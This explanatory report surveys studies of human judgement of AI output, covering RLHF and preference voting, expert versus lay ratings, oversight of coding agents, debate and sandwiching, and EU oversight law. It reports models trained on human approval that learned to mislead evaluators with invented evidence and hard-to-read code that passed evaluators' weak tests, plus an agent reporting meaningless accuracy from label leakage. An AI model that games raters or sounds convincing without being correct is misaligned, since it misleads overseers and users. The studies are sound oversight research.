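Microsoft could score MAI-DxO and the physicians because every case had a known diagnosis. Most requests to chatbots have no known correct answer. There is no reference for the right wording of a condolence letter or the best plan for a research project, so developers ask people which answers they prefer. They use these preferences to rank and train models, so a model can pick up its raters' blind spots.

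### From votes to training

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Companies use the resulting leaderboard to evaluate and advertise their models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) points out that such votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on them.

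A common way to turn votes into a ranking is to give each model a score, s, so that the probability of model A beating model B is

1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

If the scores are equal, each model wins half the time. If A wins 75% of the votes, its score is about 1.1 higher than B's.

Developers can use the same formula to score single answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model can then score any answer to a prompt, so people rate only a sample. The developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

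Developers want correct answers, but they collect opinions from people with limited time and train AI on a reward model's predictions of those opinions. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, and in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, changes in users' ratings had little to do with the quality of their work. A reward model that accurately predicts such people's opinions will reproduce their biases.

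### How rewarding polish can teach errors

Suppose a model can answer questions in two styles. Its plain answers are right 80% of the time. Its polished answers fill gaps with invented details and are right only 60% of the time. A rater rejects every answer in which she notices an error. Of the others, she approves 70% of the plain ones and 90% of the polished ones. If she notices a share d of the errors, her approval rate for a style is

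(approval when she notices no error) × (1 − d × share of wrong answers).

| Errors the rater notices | Plain answers approved | Polished answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Half | 63% | 72% |
| All | 56% | 54% |

Training on her approval will favour the polished style unless she notices more than about 91% of the errors. If she notices none, switching from plain to polished raises her approval from 70% to 90%, while the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. Out of every 100 answers, the number that are wrong but approved rises from 14 to 36. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the model had improved.

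This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned approval, and in this case invented details did.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for that task. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests.

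In the main experiment, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
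|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. When the reward model was trained on similar answers, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after RLHF, compared with 42.9% before. Each question had only two possible answers, so the error rate after RLHF was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

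After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

Later work casts doubt on how realistic this training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll conclude from the code that major bugs may account for much of the result. The code cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer in them, and the reward models did not see the passages at all. The model could therefore hardly raise its score by being correct and had to sound convincing instead. When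 the researchers corrected the problems in the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that cut-off inputs are common in practice, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the 2024 experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its training hardly rewards accuracy. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

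### Do experts and laypeople rate answers differently?

If laypeople miss errors that experts notice, the two groups should rate the same answers differently. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five physicians with ten laypeople. Both groups read answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from an online forum, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

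The physicians distinguished clearly between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right urgency, and judging its answers the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. Training a model on lay ratings of clarity might therefore make its answers worse by the physicians' standards.

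The sample is tiny, and the groups answered different questions. Laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and practical the answers were, and their ratings might have differed more between models if the researchers had asked them about accuracy. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens (a few short paragraphs), which may have lowered its ratings for completeness.

Experts and laypeople agreed much more about mental health. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions posted on a counselling website. Each question came with one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The researchers did not mention AI until participants had finished rating.

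Both groups preferred the AI answers, which they found clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists also rated the AI answers as more professionally acceptable. The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were so few of them. All 18 of their comparisons favoured the AI, but only three met the strict threshold that Wang and colleagues used to correct for multiple tests.

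Even so, about three quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model for general information about mental health, and only one of the 23 was at least somewhat likely to recommend it for the kind of advice given in therapy. These views are consistent with the ratings, because someone can prefer a particular answer and still want help from a person who will remember her next week and take responsibility for mistakes. Many therapists also worried about incorrect or harmful advice.

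The agreement between the two groups doesn't show that laypeople can judge therapeutic advice as well as therapists can. The researchers checked every answer beforehand to make sure none was harmful, which removed the cases where expertise would probably matter most. The therapist-written answers came from a public message board, where quality varies, and were shorter than the AI answers. Neither group knew whether an answer had helped the person who asked.

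In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how well people judge whether a translation is faithful. They told 306 English speakers that a system would translate a text into Chinese and back into English. Participants could compare the original with the final text, but the researchers had prepared the texts in advance. One version of the final text was a ChatGPT paraphrase meant to be easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored much of what the paraphrase left out.

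Showing people the source helped them recognise the more faithful version only when the source was easy to read. With simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02 points, although the easier version had lost far more of the original wording.

It is less clear why. Participants gave one rating for overall quality, so they may have noticed what was missing from the philosophy and decided that easier reading made up for it. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two versions at different times rather than assigning the versions at random, and the stories differed from the philosophy in more than difficulty. Participants could read both texts, unlike most people who use translations. Someone who knows no Chinese can judge whether an English translation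 reads well, but can't check it against the Chinese original.

### Experts disagree and miss things too

Expert ratings are a less stable standard than they may seem. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had rated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. When the experts rated some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of their scores stayed the same and the rest changed by one point. The sample of repeated scores may have been very small, because the reported percentages would fit as few as eight scores.

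The experts also seemed to have trouble putting their standards into words. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding the expert's own description of the criteria to information about the expert's background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't express, or described their reasons inaccurately afterwards. The method of adjusting the model may also have made poor use of the written criteria.

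AI safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals that Claude had written, then checked whether the researchers preferred the same ones. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% among the preferences that researchers now held with strong confidence. Persuasion between partners can't explain this increase, because Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of a different pair. But part of it may come from leaving out less confident judgements.

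To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that human researchers would agree with the expert labels 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% applies only to fairly clear cases. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree with each other and still choose the worse proposal.

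Experts can also miss errors they would easily recognise if they looked for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience questioned an AI system about their own papers. They first commented freely on its answers, then checked them again with a list of possible errors.

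All ten scientists noticed without help that the system had misinterpreted something in their papers. Only one noticed invented details in a citation, such as a false author or journal name, and only because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight reported such errors, though the paper's description of the results names only five. They always used the checklist second, so rereading the answers may also have helped. The scientists used an old open-source model, and newer ones may invent fewer citations, but that doesn't change the finding that people who knew the papers better than anyone mostly checked the science and overlooked the references.

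### Research ideas before and after testing

Even careful experts sometimes can't tell from a proposal whether an idea will work. In a study by Si and colleagues, language technology researchers rated ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and judged the AI's ideas more novel. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas, chosen at random within topics the researchers had selected. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from an AI system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each project took about 100 hours and ended in a short paper, which four or five other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

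The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas scored higher at the start and lower at the end, but the final differences were not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The experiment is good evidence that experts had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the AI's ideas were worse.

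Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but thought the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy use of computing power, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

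The AI also proposed more than was practical. Six of its proposals included studies with human evaluators, but the people carrying out the proposals used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six proposals did not change the conclusions.

The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most appealing of thousands of ideas tends to select some that seem better than they are.

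The later scores are still opinions and may also be biased. The AI's ideas scored a full point lower on novelty, although testing an idea doesn't make it less original. The new reviewers may have known of similar work, or disappointing results may have led them to score everything lower.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. A newer benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compares AI proposals with the research that people went on to publish. Among proposals and papers that did not match each other, experts who didn't know the source judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. The comparison probably favours people, because researchers rarely publish a project they could not carry out. But these experts noticed a weakness in the AI's ideas without waiting for results, so experts may be able to judge feasibility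 in advance if asked about it directly.

### Who can judge what

Laypeople are the best judges of whether an answer to their question felt clear, kind or relevant, so their ratings are useful for improving tone and presentation. Their ratings are a less reliable measure of understanding, because a reader can find a text clear and still misunderstand it. Laypeople can also judge whether a summary is faithful to its source when they find the source easy to read, but they need help with a difficult one.

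Judging accuracy, missing information and potential harm generally requires someone who knows the subject. Experts also overlook things and disagree, so it makes sense to give them a checklist and collect more than one opinion. A single vote for the "better" answer doesn't show whether that answer was more accurate or only more pleasant to read. Asking about clarity and accuracy separately would at least let developers decide whose judgement to use for each.

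Raters can't tell from reading alone whether advice will help a patient or a research idea will work. Someone has to follow up the patient or run the experiment, which can take a lot of work. Testing the 43 research ideas took roughly 4,400 hours. Programs can take much less work to check. Wen and colleagues' programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, far more than the study's evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead of for satisfying an imitation of a human rater, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

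## Can people oversee AI work that exceeds their own expertise?

AI agents can now carry out whole projects, such as analysing a dataset and writing up the results, for people who could not have done the work themselves. These people still have to decide whether to use the output. If they don't know the subject well enough to catch errors, they need another way to check the work or someone they trust to check it.

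### A prediction task with no outcomes to predict

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task from a real hiring test for data scientists. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. They all used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes, while job applicants had several days but worked without AI.

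The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset described how employees worked but not who had left, and the instructions said so. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute for the missing information (a *proxy label*) and work out what they could still conclude from the results.

When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it made an error known as *label leakage*. With invented figures, the error goes like this:

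1. The agent makes up a rule for who counts as having left, such as anyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager. The rule marks 200 of 1,000 employees.
2. It trains a model to predict this label from data that include working hours and meetings with managers.
3. The model learns the rule, because the label is just a formula applied to data the model can see.
4. The agent tests the model on employees it left out of the training. The same rule produced their labels, so the model does well and the agent reports an accuracy of 95%.

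This accuracy shows only that the model has rediscovered the rule. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 employees will leave, and that the rule is unrelated to who leaves. Then about 20 of the 200 marked employees will leave, the same 10% as in the whole company. A manager deciding whom to persuade to stay could do just as well by picking names at random. The accuracies of 90% or more that Ma and colleagues saw were meaningless for the same reason.

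Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of them trained one with label leakage. None of those 11 noticed, although four counted as experts. Only two participants showed that they had recognised or avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

### Finished work and understood work

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-reported experience, habits and confidence in data science. These reports are more informative than a single self-rating, but they don't test knowledge. After the task, the researchers asked participants about their own work, for example what counted as leaving in their model and which data it used.

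| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Ran all the code and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete on average, but they understood less of it. Only one of ten novices could explain which data their model used, compared with four of seven experts. But three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. Experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One of them handed the task to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing their output.

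The seven participants who best understood their work completed an average of 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score (p = 0.015). Two designers completed everything but scored zero on understanding. One of them sent the agent only two messages, the instructions and a question about whether the prototype met them. A data scientist who answered every question correctly completed only 12.5% of the task. The time limit probably worsened this trade-off between understanding and completion, since careful participants might have finished if they'd had days to work.

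Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably more complete or valid. Trust also correlated with expertise (0.51), so some of this confidence may have come from knowing more about data science. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality.

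Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypothesis-generating because the sample was small and all the participants came from one company and worked on one task with one agent. Even the large gap in understanding could be due to chance, since a standard t-test on the reported averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.12. The number of people who missed the leakage is more striking, but leakage is only one kind of error.

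Participants also checked a prepared analysis for mistakes, this time without AI. They were fairly good at catching mistakes they could see in the text. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the software it was about. But nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. To catch this, they only had to compare the text with the number.

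Using AI to check the work didn't reliably catch the leakage either. Two participants asked agents to review their work, and neither review found it. The researchers used an AI model to help grade the work and had to correct 15 of its 160 scores. Most of the corrections were to scores for the validity of participants' models, where the AI sometimes overlooked leakage.

### Trusting an expert who uses AI

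When people can't check work themselves, they often rely on the judgement of someone who can. This is called *epistemic dependence*. For example, a patient may not know what a good ultrasound scan looks like, so she has to trust the technician. If the technician uses AI, she depends on both the technician and the AI.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 online participants to play students planning their courses with a human advisor. For about half of them, the advisor overlooked an invalid choice of course. Depending on the version, the advisor then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or worked with an assistant that flagged the mistake automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants rated how likely they would be to use the advisor again, from 1 to 7:

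| How the advisor's work was checked | No mistake | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI, when the advisor asked | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Mistakes also reduced trust in the advisor. Trust seemed to fall less with AI, but the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught a mistake than when there was no mistake to catch. They had little to judge it by, because it was always right and gave no explanations.

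Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment in a medical setting. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and showed them a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The final scan was always satisfactory, but mistakes along the way again lowered people's ratings of the technician.

This time the kind of checking also affected how participants rated the technician's expertise. Across scans with and without mistakes, the average rating was 5.7 out of 7 when AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when he asked the AI to check, and 4.6 when he used a reference book. The technician was equally competent in all three versions, so the ratings seem to reflect how the checking looked to participants. A few commented that asking the AI suggested uncertainty or inexperience, though others thought it was conscientious.

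It is reasonable to trust an expert less after seeing a mistake, but clients see only some mistakes. They may therefore prefer a careless expert whose errors stay hidden to a careful one who finds and corrects errors in front of them. Neither experiment included an AI that gave bad advice, so we don't know whether clients would notice if an expert accepted it.

### Sandwiching tests

Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes one way to test a proposed method, called *sandwiching*. A non-expert supervises a model that is capable of the task, and an expert who can reliably judge the result scores it afterwards, so the model is "sandwiched" between the two people. The closer the non-expert's results come to what an expert supervisor would achieve, the better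 the method works.

In an encouraging early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people may have achieved this with little oversight of the model, by giving their own answers to factual questions when they knew them and otherwise accepting the model's.

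Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them, which are as hard for the model as the rest. If she answers those herself and accepts the model's answers to the others, she will get 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 76% right, beating the model without evaluating anything it says. If the model improves to 98%, she will get 98.4%. Her advantage over the model falls from 6 percentage points to 0.4, although she knows as much as before.

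Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer without help, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people answered 55% of the questions correctly alone and 71% after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model was right on 75%, so people would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

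In the second experiment, people had much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They got 74% right, or 73% when GPT-4 also gave them a list of things to look up. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, which would again have given 75%. They had also become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

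GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and a newer one might give non-experts more useful help. But newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, and the remaining ones may be harder to find.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, the judge would only have to follow the argument and could decide without solving the problem.

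*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the benefit was inconsistent without that advantage.

In one of the most encouraging experiments for human judges, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, with three short turns each. The judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

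So debate helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% of judges (53 of 92) were right, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Confidence was also somewhat informative for individual judges. In the two experiments pooled for this analysis, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judgements.

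AI judges did not consistently benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate succeeded more often than three other kinds of oversight, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

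### Splitting up the work

Another approach is to divide a task into parts that are easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts may still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment proves. Nobody knows how often AI safety research can be divided into parts that are each easier to judge than the whole.

Experts in different fields can also each contribute part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out a heart condition.

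Suppose each question has five possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. Whenever the AI is wrong, there is a one in four chance that it gave the answer the specialist ruled out. If the AI gives a ruled-out answer on 5% of the questions, it must be wrong on about 20%. Researchers can therefore estimate its accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, but they won't know where most of the errors are.

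These methods remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### When a computer checks every step

Computers can check mathematical proofs that are too long for anyone to read. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude and Levent Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break, but the communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks.

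Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it can't confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function (a point where the function equals zero) has a real part of ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone mistakenly wrote a statement that covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would be true because no such zeros exist. Lean would accept a fairly short proof of it, but the hypothesis would remain unproven.

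People who know the mathematics therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, including the one for the zeta function. They also have to check that the proof doesn't depend on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is far less work than reading the proof, but a non-expert couldn't do it.

Most work has no such exact statement to check. In the employee example, a computer could confirm that the code ran properly and that the model predicted 95% of the labels correctly. The mistake was treating those labels as a record of who had left.

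### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must provide these systems in a way that enables overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems;
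- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *the eu ai act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

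The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. It also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

### Can overseers do what the law expects?

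Some requirements in Article 14 are easy to meet and test. For example, an inspector can press a stop button and see whether the system stops. Establishing whether an overseer understands a system is harder, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective oversight.

People don't always take in what they are told about a system's limitations. Ma and colleagues told their 20 participants in the instructions that the dataset did not record who had left, but eight could not correctly say afterwards whether it did. People who are aware of automation bias may also still be subject to it. Recchia and colleagues told the freelancers that the AI was right most of the time but not always, but the freelancers still became more confident in its wrong answers.

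Interpreting output correctly may require subject knowledge, as the meaningless accuracy figures showed. But experts don't automatically make good overseers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with subject knowledge had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. This is thorough, but it takes much of the time the AI was meant to save, and overseers who can't do the task themselves can't use this method.

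Article 14 has a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But two people looking at the same misleading picture may well make the same mistake, which would make the second check much less useful.

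A company could therefore formally meet the requirements while its overseers miss most errors. The requirements are more realistic for a system that does one narrow task, because the company can measure how often the system fails and tell overseers which cases to watch for. To test its oversight, the company could mix known errors into the system's output and count how many the overseers catch and how many correct results they reject.

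## What brings expectations closer to what AI can do?

Developers can tell people what to expect before they use an AI system, or give them better signals while they use it. They can also change the model, or choose tasks that it can do well enough. Most tests of these remedies have measured what people say about a system, such as how satisfied they are or how accurate they think it is. Evidence of better decisions is scarcer, and comes mainly from an experiment in which an AI sometimes declined to give advice and from Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that more people delegated well when the AI had no human-like features.

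### Telling people in advance

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested three ways of preparing people for a simulated email assistant. It highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests, which users could click to add the meeting to their calendar. In pretests, people expected the assistant to work about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most users.

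- An *accuracy indicator* showed a half-filled gauge and the figure of 50%.
- An *example-based explanation* showed how the assistant would classify four sentences, one of them apparently wrongly, and explained that it looked for phrases typical of meeting requests.
- A *control slider* let people choose between fewer detections, with more missed requests, and more detections, with more false alarms.

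In the first study, each technique changed the belief it targeted. People who saw the accuracy indicator expected the assistant to work about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who didn't. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 50%, but still too high even though they had just read that figure. The examples raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 5.4 to 5.9 out of 7, though nobody tested whether they could predict the assistant's mistakes. The slider made people feel more in control, and the accuracy indicator made them feel less in control.

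### Equal accuracy, different errors

A single accuracy figure also hides what kind of errors a system makes. Suppose two assistants each read the same 100 emails, 40 of which contain a meeting request:

| | Requests found | Requests missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Assistant 2 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

If it takes five seconds to ignore a false alarm and a minute to deal with a missed request, Assistant 1's errors take up a little over 5 minutes of its user's time, and Assistant 2's take up more than 16. With film recommendations, a false alarm might be worse than a miss, because viewers rarely notice when a system fails to suggest a good film.

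In their second study, Kocielnik and colleagues had 325 people each handle 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions classified ten emails correctly, but one made eight false alarms and two misses, while the other made two false alarms and eight misses. People thought the version with more false alarms worked about 71% of the time and the other worked about 58% of the time. They were also more willing to accept the version with more false alarms. On questions such as whether they would use it, it averaged 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the other. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believe that false alarms annoy users more than misses do.

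Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that false alarms were easier to recover from. However, the people whose assistant missed more requests also had more meetings to schedule in total, which may explain part of the difference. Both versions found five real requests, so the emails must have contained seven requests in one version and 13 in the other.

Preparing people made no significant difference overall. It raised acceptance only for the version with many misses, from 4.56 to 5.23, and the unprepared group in that comparison had just 23 people. The slider had the clearest effect, although the researchers had set in advance which errors the assistant would make, so moving the slider apparently didn't change them. Prepared people were no better at handling the emails and not significantly faster. The techniques made some users more content with a poor assistant, which might matter more to a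 company than it should to its customers.

### Wording that shows how sure the model is

Even if people know how often an assistant is right, they need a signal with each answer to judge which ones to believe. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, language models wrote explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty.

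The experiment showed the phrases regardless of how confident the model really was. The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's internal confidence, p, using two thresholds:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂.

They kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to fit this rule. In these cases, the gap between people's confidence and the models' actual accuracy (the calibration gap) was much smaller, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that consistently followed the rule, so it is unclear whether people would learn to rely on the phrases over time or stop noticing them.

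Participants' own answers did not improve, as mentioned earlier, but the wording could still help people who have somewhere else to turn. Suppose a model says it is sure of 60 answers, of which 80% are right, and unsure of 40, of which 40% are right. Its user has a colleague who would get 90% right but has time for only 40 questions:

| What the user does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 64 |
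| Sends 40 questions chosen at random to the colleague | 74 |
| Sends the 40 "not sure" questions to the colleague | 84 |

The colleague does the same amount of work in the last two cases, so the ten extra right answers come entirely from knowing which answers to doubt.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its reasoning worse. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When Steyvers and colleagues asked for an uncertain tone, the answer included a claim that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knew no physics might have rejected the correct answer because of this error. They tested older models on questions with short answers, so a long report that mixes solid and doubtful claims may need a different approach.

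### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A system can go further and withhold advice that is likely to be poor, which is called *abstention*. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, published in October 2026, tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get.

The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. They first chose an option by themselves, then saw the AI's message and could change their minds. For one group, the AI always gave advice. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice:

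| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted, high self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Advice accepted, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
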